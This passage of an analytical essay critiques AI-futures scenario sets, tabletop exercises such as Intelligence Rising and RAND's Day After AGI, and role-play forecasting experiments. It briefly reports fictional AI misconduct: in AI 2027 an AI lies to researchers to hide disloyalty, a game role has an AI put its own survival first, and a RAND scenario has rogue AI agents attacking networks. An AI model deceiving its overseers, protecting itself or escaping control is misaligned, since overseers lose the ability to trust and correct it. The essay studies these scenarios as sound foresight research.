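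MACTOR requires participants to state how powerful they think each actor is, and others can then dispute the score. But its arithmetic treats the step from threatening an actor's mission to threatening its existence as no bigger than any other step. It also counts what an actor could do, whether or not it would. The cloud company ranks as the strongest actor because it could shut the developer down, even though doing so would lose it a large customer. The table also records positions at only one point in time, so if the developer came to accept a review after seeing a rival punished, participants would have to fill it in again.

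### Scenarios that leave out the reader's own government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) combined axes with morphological analysis. Officials wrote the scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, consulted more than 70 experts, and published them in April 2025. They chose five critical uncertainties: AI capability, access to systems, safety, how widely people use AI, and the geopolitical context. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every pair of outcomes for consistency and discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

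The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. For global cooperation the scores are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so countries don't cooperate well in any of the five. The office says it left out largely favourable futures because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers a problem. A department could use the set to test whether a plan survives rivalry between states, but not whether it would make good use of an international agreement.

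Companies and foreign governments act in these scenarios, but the British government introduces no new policy in any of them. The office calls this "policy off" and admits that such inaction is implausible. It uses this approach because an official who wants to test a new rule needs a future in which the rule doesn't exist yet. However, the scenarios can't show how other actors would respond to new British policy. If a British licensing rule led developers to launch later in the UK, the official would have to work that out separately. This limitation may be tolerable for a medium-sized country, but an American set built the same way would be of little use, because US decisions on chips and models change what almost every other actor can do.

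The Government Office for Science published the successor, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Officials kept the method but rewrote the evidence and all five stories. AI had become much more capable, and investment and use had grown. Geopolitics had also shifted, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model and the US government now put growth ahead of safety. After comments from reviewers, officials also made job losses a sixth uncertainty. The old set had combined job losses with adoption, which confused how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

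The office added one entirely new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It partly fills the gap on cooperation by having allied countries agree on shared safety standards, although nobody can easily check who complies.

The scales also changed between the two sets. In the first set, AI Disappoints scored 1 for capability, with systems only somewhat better than those of the early 2020s. Slow Burn also scores 1 in the new set, even though AI writes nearly all code in that scenario. A plan that passed a test against the slow scenario of 2023 therefore needs testing again.

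The British government still takes no new action in the 2026 set, and other actors' decisions mostly appear as background conditions. In the Take-Off scenario, the United States controls access to the most powerful systems and a race with China pushes safety aside, but the summary doesn't show anyone making these decisions. The office published the set three days after the American order against Anthropic. A British department reading Take-Off would find American control over access, but not the kind of dispute that had just led to it.

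### Decisions that drop out during filtering

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The centre, a think tank in Brussels, built them between August 2024 and April 2025 and gave them no probabilities. It started from 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

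The Centre for Future Generations narrowed its list to nine factors by removing those it judged too early or too late in the chain of causes. The ones it considered too early included the 2024 US election, Chinese action against Taiwan, and a leading company crossing its own safety threshold without the safeguards it had promised. All three depend on decisions by particular actors, and the last would show whether a developer keeps a promise to pause. Such events can still appear in a scenario's plot, as an invasion of Taiwan does in the ending called Hot War, but the set doesn't systematically compare futures with and without them.

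Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The centre describes four rules for discarding some of them, and applying all four leaves 210. The larger proportional cut, from 210 to about ten storylines, came when the team then grouped similar combinations and judged which groups mattered most for policy.

One rule excludes a US–China arms race unless AI has already automated AI research. The centre applies this as a check on plausibility, but it is a prediction about two governments. It excludes the possibility that either government might start racing because it expected automation soon. Another rule excludes futures without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of all others while the American lead over China is under a year. Both conditions are met if a Chinese developer is a year ahead, so the rule, read literally, also excludes that future.

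Some assumptions about actors changed after 20 outside experts commented on drafts. The centre had first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Experts said governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, and the Arms Race scenario now includes both endings. The centre kept people from industry out of the group to protect its independence, which was sensible but excluded those who know most about how developers make decisions.

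In the Plateau scenario, the two endings diverge because of a technical result, and the actors' choices come afterwards. The fictional company FrontierAI gambles on a huge training run, which disappoints in one ending and succeeds in the other. In the second ending, a rival releases the weights of a powerful model with protections against misuse, governments decline to restrict it, and a research group breaks the protections. The reader learns much about why the company and the governments acted as they did, but sees no version in which they acted differently.

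*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, represents actors simply by how many are at the frontier (many, two or one). It reports on a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined the three actor counts with five paths for AI capability and two levels of human control, giving 30 combinations. They picked five to discuss, favouring extreme and neglected cases.

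The number of actors matters a great deal in two of the five scenarios. In Hypercompetition, at least two actors have superintelligence that they can control, and the main danger is war. In Hyperpower, only one actor does, and the danger is worldwide tyranny. The leading actor may be a company or a state. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that the two may want different things, but they put both under the same heading.

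They also list what makes the number of actors rise or fall, and much of the list is government decisions, such as forcing companies to merge, enforcing competition law or restricting chips. The number is therefore endogenous, and officials in the room worked for a government that might influence it. The scenarios nonetheless take it as given, which suited a one-day exercise on what each world would mean for national security. A second exercise could have asked participants how Canada or its allies might change the number.

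These scenario sets are less independent than they look. Cass-Beggs and da Mota belonged to the Centre for Future Generations' expert group, as did two AI 2027 authors. The centre also treated the British set as support for its choice of method. If they all expect rivalry between the United States and China, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among groups that had never talked to one another.

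### AI 2027 and its one marked choice

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story that later splits in two. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his co-authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

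The leading developer in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about work that might have exposed its disloyalty, and the news leaks. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, OpenBrain and senior defence officials must decide whether to carry on or return to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but uncertain, China is only a few months behind, and the decision-makers would lose power by slowing down. The story's two endings follow from this choice.

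Here the reader can see what the decision-makers know and what they stand to lose, which a position on an axis leaves out. But only this small group faces a marked choice. For everyone else, including rival companies and the Chinese leadership, the authors used the method the AI Futures Project describes, repeatedly asking what would happen next and writing down one answer. The group's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two close competitors.

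A story that gives one answer at each step becomes less likely as it gets longer. If it contains ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. Added detail makes a story more convincing to most readers but less likely to come true exactly as written. The authors accept that they describe one of many possible futures, and they argue that being concrete lets others check their claims.

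### Grading the scenario's pace

The AI Futures Project began checking its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares the part of the story set in 2025 with what happened. For each number it had predicted, the group estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Its overall figure was about 0.65, and it judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. It revised the overall figure upwards in July 2026.

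The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, the predicted rise was from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annual revenue was roughly $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the leading company in the story reached in June.

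The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project grouped the 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Averaging the predictions directly gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The Project prefers the lower, category-based figure because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which it considers a less central sign of progress. To illustrate the difference, suppose the seven computing predictions are exactly on schedule and the other eight, spread over four categories, are all at 0.55. The direct average is 0.76, but the average of the five categories is 0.64.

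The result also depends on the comparison chosen. One prediction concerned the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line they originally showed readers, which contained an error.

Forecasters who grade themselves make all such decisions knowing which answer would flatter them, and they also decide what their own words meant. In the scenario, the forecasters predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots turned on users unprompted. Then Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters list this as a possible counterexample but leave it unsettled, because users had partly provoked it.

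In their favour, they published the spreadsheet behind the numbers and used the less flattering average as their headline figure. The grades would still be more credible if they came from people with no stake in the result, using rules written before 2025.

The authors also use the 65% figure to adjust their forecast. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

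Grading AI 2027 by its pace treats the scenario as a fixed sequence of events that can happen faster or slower. A figure such as 65% works fairly well for revenue or test scores, but poorly for the scenario's central choice, in which a board decides whether to slow down or race, because the two options lead to different events. The grading covers 2025, before that choice arises, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the authors understand how companies and governments decide.

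### AI 2040 and leaders who cooperate

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that the group doesn't expect to happen. In its main scenario, Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the threat of destroying each other's computing power deters both sides from cheating. *AI 2040* presents these consequences as predictions of what would happen if the deal were made. It contrasts Plan A with four other plans, which cover the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence or fail to.

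The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls Plan A a wish list in which America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally. British officials take nearly the opposite approach in the UK scenarios, keeping their own government inactive so that readers can try out policies. AI 2040 instead specifies the American policy and explores where it leads.

Critics doubt that the leaders in Plan A would behave as described. A columnist wrote in Semafor's *View* that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The plan's authors say they wrote the scenario to stress-test their proposal, and that most AI policies fall apart when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a test of a policy can't simply assume the political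 change the policy depends on.

He also reports that the authors individually give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the deal collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years. If the 48% assumes that the deal goes into effect, the chance of a deal that happens and stays largely intact for ten years is about 2% to 8%.

The AI Futures Project had partly answered this in its launch post, which says that Plan A is what should happen and is "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo's remarks to Semafor don't add much on this point, because the columnist had asked whether a more hopeful message would sell better. He replied that the group aimed for careful analysis over persuasion. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he argued that superintelligence is probably only a few years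 away. If he is right, even a small chance of a good agreement may be worth pursuing, but the urgency doesn't make the agreement more likely.

Friedman's objection is sound against anyone who cites AI 2040 as evidence that the two governments would cooperate. It has less force against the narrower claim that the deal would work if they signed it, which could be true even if the chance of signing is only 5%. But the two questions are hard to separate, because whatever leads the governments to sign will also affect how well the deal works. Leaders who had just lived through a frightening AI accident would probably accept intrusive inspections, while leaders who signed to win a trade concession might look for exceptions within a year.

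## Role-play exercises and what recurs in them

The writer of a scenario decides what every actor in it does, whereas in a tabletop exercise several people with opposing interests make those decisions. Whoever plays the Chinese president can refuse the deal that the American president was counting on, or sign it and cheat. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on earlier work on games and forecasting to list conditions that make role-play worthwhile. The outcome should depend on several decision-makers in conflict, nobody should have a full list of their options, and large changes should be likely, all of which is true of AI policy.

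The designers of an exercise choose the actors, set the speed of technical progress and appoint someone to rule on whether a move succeeds. A pattern that recurs across games may come from those choices, from the kind of people who play, or from the situation the game imitates. It is good evidence about real governments and companies only if it comes from the situation.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

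Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-plays that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017, and its makers gave it fixed rules in 2019. They want players to learn about AI risk and explore how AI could develop. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge lists five versions on its web page *Intelligence Rising*, including an educational board game.

Players usually form four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). In the 2020 version each team had two roles, such as a president and a defence minister, or a chief executive and the head of the AI lab. In Intelligence Rising's briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organisers ask players to act as their character might.

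Each turn represents about two years. The facilitator describes the state of the world, and the teams negotiate before each commits to two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. Players can propose any policy action, such as a treaty, a recruitment drive or a cyberattack, but the limit of two means they must choose. Teams can keep their actions or research secret, and no team sees what the others have chosen that turn. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, announces the public results and privately tells each team the results of its secret moves.

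Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. The online version, which the designers began testing in 2020, has one branch for AI that handles language and models the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Products along the way bring "concerns", which are harms such as misinformation that players can try to reduce.

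Dice rolls determine whether research succeeds. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it had assigned to a project. As a hypothetical example, if a project needed at least one six, it would succeed 17% of the time with one unit of talent and 52% of the time with four. The facilitator also keeps scores for each team's budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power, and uses them to judge policy actions.

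Suppose Microsoft has signed a treaty promising to do no frontier research until safety work is complete, but its players secretly continue the research. The Chinese government's players use one of their two actions for a secret break-in at Microsoft. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, rolls the dice and privately tells the Chinese players what their spies found. In the next negotiation, the Chinese president knows that Microsoft is breaking the treaty, and Microsoft's players don't know they have been found out. The players created this situation themselves, and their next decisions depend on it.

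A team that reaches the top of the tree chooses whether to deploy its system. If the team deploys it, another roll determines whether the system is safe. Afterwards the facilitator reveals the secrets, and players can object to rulings they thought were wrong.

### Where the designers' assumptions enter

Early free-form games also had roles for the European Union, campaigners and academics. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report that players who could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it directly had few moves and rarely changed the outcome much. This is one reason they think four teams are enough for a plausible story, though they concede that focusing on large firms reduces start-ups to little more than occasional shocks. The evidence is partly circular, because the facilitator decides how much a protest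 or a European law achieves, and a facilitator who thinks campaigners are powerless will tend to give their actions little effect.

The rules also make some moves harder than others. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator usually requires it to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit from the company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often helps China. This difference may well be real, but the games can't confirm it because the designers wrote it into the rules.

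The designers deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates, partly to persuade players that rapid change was possible and partly to keep world politics recognisable throughout. They later judged this pace more accurate than they had expected, although they had not specifically anticipated ChatGPT. Avin and colleagues say they point out the sped-up timeline to players in every debrief.

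Facilitators also differ in how they rule on players' decisions, most of which are free-form policy actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that rulings varied on matters as important as nationalisation and the safety of an advanced system. Two groups could therefore make the same choices and reach different outcomes.

Even a seemingly neutral rule can build in an assumption about AI risk. Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any one of the systems is unsafe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the story ends well 64% of the time with two deployments and 51% with three. Under this rule, each extra developer that deploys adds risk, however careful it is. Someone who believed that a safe system could contain an unsafe one would have written a different rule, and players would have learned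 a different lesson about competition.

### What three facilitators remembered from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Their data are the recollections of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had designed the game and who wrote the study with Alexander Saeri. Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator that person's own post-game forms, asked each to list answers to three questions, and led a session in which they grouped the answers.

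This procedure is more careful than asking three people what they remember, but the facilitators had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games and written client reports for about a quarter, so they must have relied mainly on memory for many of the rest. People tend to remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one that ended uneventfully. The three had also exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. They mostly use words such as "most" or "quite a few", instead of counts, to describe how common a pattern was.

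When research was public, companies almost always raced. They spent a good deal of time telling both governments how much safety mattered, but put most of their research into making AI more capable and turned to safety only near the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) quoted the study's summary, which says more broadly that a race "generally emerges" between firms. That version omits the condition that research is public, which matters for judging how secrecy would affect a race.

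Teams also divided along national lines. Players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company often spent most of the game at the same table without being told to. American companies usually sided with their government too, but wanted favours in return and deceived it far more often. Governments were slow, and reacted to problems instead of preparing for them. The global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10, could fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

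Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. In those games the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme chose to cheat.

In about a third of the more recent games, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan and took over the plants of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker, mainly because of the computing power at stake. The invasions set American companies back, but disrupting the chip supply tended to slow AI development without stopping it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Taiwan often comes up but doesn't usually decide the outcome.

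No team in these games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. In some games, players agreed to pause before anyone had developed it, and those games often avoided catastrophe.

### Exercises with other aims

Some organisations run exercises that resemble Intelligence Rising only in outline. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session that the AI Futures Project ran on the world of AI 2027. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the United States, RAND runs the "Day After AGI" exercise series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from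 the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) covers four runs of one scenario from the series.

| Exercise | Described by | Purpose | Players | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Teach AI risk and explore futures | Usually 8–12, most with some knowledge of AI | Rival teams, several turns, free choice of moves |
| AI Futures Project | Adler | Explore endings beyond the two in AI 2027 | About 12, with experience in fields such as AI and national security | Separate roles, including the AI; each 30-minute round covers a few months |
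| RAND Europe | Shamir and colleagues | Prepare senior officials for AI risks | 15–20 senior officials in each session | One cabinet, two turns |
| Day After AGI | Smith and colleagues | Find out what a US response to a crisis would need | 10–16, chosen for career and knowledge | One group of advisers, two turns in two hours |

Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, and it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. Others played the American president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. Adler remarks that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be, so such a system may be capable of more than the game showed.

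In Adler's session, AI improved at the speed forecast in AI 2027. Earlier exercises had helped Kokotajlo and colleagues write that scenario, and later exercises then used its timeline. A session like Adler's can show what people do if AI moves that fast, but its agreement with the scenario isn't evidence that the timeline is right.

In the RAND Europe sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, officials played cabinet members whose government had funded an AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers could pressure the developer, but that meant admitting a mistake and harming a company they had publicly backed. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which removed the ministers' earlier leverage over the attacks.

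Officials argued over whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem. They had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on what its developer told them. They asked for their own technical staff and for thresholds, agreed in advance, for treating an AI incident as a crisis. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

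The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a huge cyberattack of unclear origin on the United States. The players play senior members of the National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the second turn, about a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused the attack and are spreading through the world's networks. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they gave priority to finding out who was responsible. They also asked for faster analysis of AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance.

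Other scenarios in the series cover different dangers. The first published report was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). The proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include earlier warning of biological threats and closer monitoring of how AI capabilities spread.

RAND's exercises are much less interactive than Intelligence Rising. All the players are on the same side, and the designers have written the second turn in advance. A minister can argue with a colleague, but no player represents FlowGPT's developer and decides whether to resist an order. This format suits an exercise about what a government needs in the first week of a crisis, but it gives little information about how a developer or a foreign state would respond, which Intelligence Rising was designed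 to explore.

### Why the same things keep happening

Governments in Intelligence Rising are slow largely because of how the game is designed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. A government gets only two policy actions in two years, and American players often use theirs to try to win the next election.

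The rules of the exercises don't fully explain how players behaved. Some government players kept working on misinformation and data rules while companies were close to radically transformative AI, and many struggled to think of effective regulations. The RAND Europe sessions provide some independent support, because real officials in a quite different exercise also lost time deciding what they were dealing with, although that scenario's design made the crisis hard to recognise.

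Since 2023, some games of Intelligence Rising have included a "policy tree", a set of policy options based on recent research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left these games out of their study to keep the rules consistent. Comparing them with the games that had no policy tree would help show whether governments in the games were slow to act because they lacked policy ideas.

The findings about China depend heavily on who was playing. Players tended to be young, educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans, mostly from circles interested in AI risk. Many felt less at ease playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and the facilitators doubt that players who felt confident in a role portrayed it more accurately. Players portrayed the Chinese government as more predictable than the American one and at least as careful about safety.

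The facilitators write that, over the years, they became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Their reasons include the view that losing a race would be better than a global catastrophe. But to the extent that China's careful behavior in the games also changed their minds, they were relying on how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. Games with Chinese officials or China specialists playing the Chinese government would provide much better evidence.

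Even American players had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one after an election. The study also finds that such a change of party usually damages trust and agreements between countries. Some of that damage may come from players exaggerating the difference between the parties when they act it out.

National blocs in these games could result from the choice of roles. When each country has one government and one company, each team's obvious ally is the other team from its own country. Avin and colleagues saw more variety in their early games, where alliances between governments could also hold. A game with two American companies competing for the same government contract, or with a European team that buys from both sides, would be a harder test of whether AI development divides along national lines.

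No team delayed deployment, and the players' beliefs can't easily explain why. Many players cared about AI safety, and in almost every game at least one team took up the cause, so their views should have made delay more likely. If the choice came up in 40 independent games and no team delayed, we can be about 95% confident that such players would delay less than 7% of the time under these rules.

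But the rules also strongly encourage deployment. Several teams often reach the top of the tree on the final turn, and a team that waits then has no later turn in which to release a safer system. A real company can hold a model back for six months and release it afterwards, and some developers did pause work over safety concerns in 2026. Players who risk the safety roll and fail also suffer no real harm. Facilitators could test the effect of the final turn by rolling a die after each turn to decide whether the game continues, so that nobody knows in advance which turn is the last.

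Of the patterns that recur in these games, the race between companies is the one most plausibly explained by the situation companies face. Companies race when each gains a lot from being first, can't check what its rivals are doing, and bears only part of the harm from an accident. Real AI companies face something like all three conditions. But the games add less evidence for this explanation than 43 repetitions suggest, because the designers built the same incentives into the victory conditions and gave the fastest researchers more ways to attract talent. The games mainly show that intelligent people who want to be careful will still race under those incentives.

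Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and they would like other teams to design and run their own games in other regions and with other kinds of players. If a pattern recurred with different rules, players and facilitators, it would be reasonable to expect it outside the games too.

### Games as a source of options and plans

Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of the Day After AGI exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". How often something happens in a game hardly matters for this purpose. If one group of players finds that a response plan fails because nobody knows who launched the attack, planners can check the real plan for the same weakness without knowing how likely such an attack is.

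Smith and colleagues argue that games are especially useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter. They also think governments will probably make much of their policy on advanced AI in response to crises, because its effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. If so, a rehearsal that reveals a missing phone line or legal power is well worth two hours of an official's time. The FlowGPT exercise is a good example, because its second turn exposes any plan that works only while one cooperative company controls the dangerous model.

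Players can also find moves that designers haven't thought of. Avin and colleagues report that some players invented products and founded organisations outside the game's research system. They had advised players to be realistic but not too conservative, so that about one action in ten would be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. An unlikely move deserves a closer look when it makes sense to someone who has played an actor for three hours, even if most groups would never try it.

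The ideas still need checking after the exercise. A player can order a step that no law permits, and a facilitator who doesn't know the law may let it succeed. Lists of desired capabilities also need costing, because players can easily ask for backup communications and a team of AI experts when they don't have to cut another programme to pay for them.

Games also leave out possibilities that their players find hard to believe. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, although the East India Company is a partial precedent. Their resistance may have been sensible, but a group that rejects a possibility at the start won't plan for it.

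### Why frequencies in games aren't probabilities

It is tempting to read "about a third of the more recent games" as a one-in-three chance that China will seize Taiwan's chip plants. That figure combines how often the Chinese team tried with how often the facilitator and the dice let it succeed:

$$P(\text{seizure}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose the team attempted an amphibious invasion in half the games and succeeded in two thirds of its attempts, so that a third of all games included a successful invasion. A stricter facilitator who let only one attempt in three succeed would cut that frequency to one sixth, even if the players behaved the same way. The players would probably also try less often once they expected to fail. The figure therefore partly reflects a few facilitators' views on whether an invasion would succeed, which a military analyst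 could judge better.

The length of the period also matters, since a one-in-three chance over a ten-year game is equivalent to about 4% a year. The games also compress a great deal of AI progress into that period, which makes chips more valuable and an attack more tempting than slower progress would.

Running more games doesn't solve this. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the centre has run hundreds of simulations, and Girven calls the record of discussions and decisions a growing empirical base. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once a scenario has had enough runs, in order to judge which policies are best. More runs will reduce the effect of chance, but not an error that every run shares. If an event happens in a fraction $f$ of games and its real probability is $p$, the typical error after $n$ independent games is

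$$\sqrt{(f-p)^2 + \frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

If an event has a real probability of 10% but happens in a third of games, estimating its probability from how often it happens in the games gives a typical error of 24.5 percentage points after 40 games and 23.5 after 400.

Researchers can learn more from the difference between two versions of a game than from how often something happens in one. They could give a randomly chosen half of the groups in the FlowGPT exercise a threshold for declaring a crisis, then compare how many groups in each half reach a decision in the first turn. Both halves would have the same scenario and the same kind of players, so many errors would affect both equally. Researchers would need about 20 groups of each kind, or about 40 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 30% in the share of groups that fail to decide. That total is nearly as many games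 as Intelligence Rising's facilitators covered in four years, but it is feasible with a two-hour exercise. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take almost 400 groups of each kind, so this approach suits plans that ought to make a large difference.

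## Experiments on predicting what actors will decide

The surest way to test whether role-play predicts real decisions is to have people act out real conflicts without telling them the outcomes, then compare their decisions with what happened. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School did this with strikes, business deals and a near-war. None of the conflicts involved AI, but the experiments still offer the most direct evidence on whether people forecast a dispute better by acting it out than by thinking about it.

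### From six conflicts to eight

Green's first comparison, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), used six real conflicts. Participants received a description of a conflict that stopped just before the decision, usually with names disguised, and a list of three to six possible decisions. Some read the material and picked the most likely decision, which Green calls unaided judgement. Game theorists did the same by email. Others, mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups, with one person per role, and the group's decision became its forecast. Green later called this simulated interaction.

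The role-players were right in 64% of their forecasts, the game theorists in 37% and the people using unaided judgement in 28%. Guessing would have scored 27%. These averages weight each conflict equally. The participants were 933 role-players, 290 people using unaided judgement and 21 game theorists. Many of the results came from Armstrong's earlier experiments. *Role playing* (Armstrong, 2001) had reported 56% accuracy for role-play and 16% for unaided opinion in five situations.

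One of the six conflicts, Panalba Drug Policy, greatly raised the game theorists' average, which falls to 28% without it. In this conflict, the board of a pharmaceutical company decided what to do about a drug that was causing a conflict with its consumers. Game theorists were right 84% of the time, but the exercise included no consumers or regulators for the board to respond to.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) left out Panalba and added three conflicts. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined data.

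| Conflict | What the parties disagreed about | Guessing | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | Dutch government support for artists | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | American football players' share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | A bid for a regional phone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
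| Zenith Investment | Whether a steelmaker should buy new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance | The pay grade of one employee's job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | Iraq's access to the Euphrates below a Syrian dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute | A nurses' pay strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The last column is based on 105 simulated interactions with 492 participants, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003). The number of conflicts matters more than the number of simulations or participants, because all groups playing the same conflict depend on the same description and list of answers. Simulated interaction beat unaided judgement in all eight conflicts, by 31 percentage points on average. A 95% confidence interval for the advantage would run from about 17 to 45 points if the eight were a random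 sample of conflicts, but they weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Taking the most common decision among the groups worked better than relying on any single group. It was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. In Telco Takeover, only four groups in ten chose the correct decision, but it was still the most common because the other six split between the remaining options. The most common decision was wrong only in Artists Protest, where the government gave in to the artists' demands and most groups expected something milder.

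Few people would have predicted this ranking. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 listeners, including academics, students and police educators, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for novices in simulated interaction and 30% for novices using their own judgement.

### The nurses' strike

Nurses Dispute is one of only two conflicts whose list of possible decisions was drawn up before the real parties settled. The nurses went on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency appointed a mediator. The chief negotiators on both sides cooperated with Green, and the nurses' negotiator considered his description fair and accurate.

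Each group had two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. Players read their role before the description of the dispute, so that they would consider the facts from the viewpoint of a manager or a nurse, for example. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and agreed on a time and place to negotiate. They could improvise as long as they stayed consistent with their role and the description.

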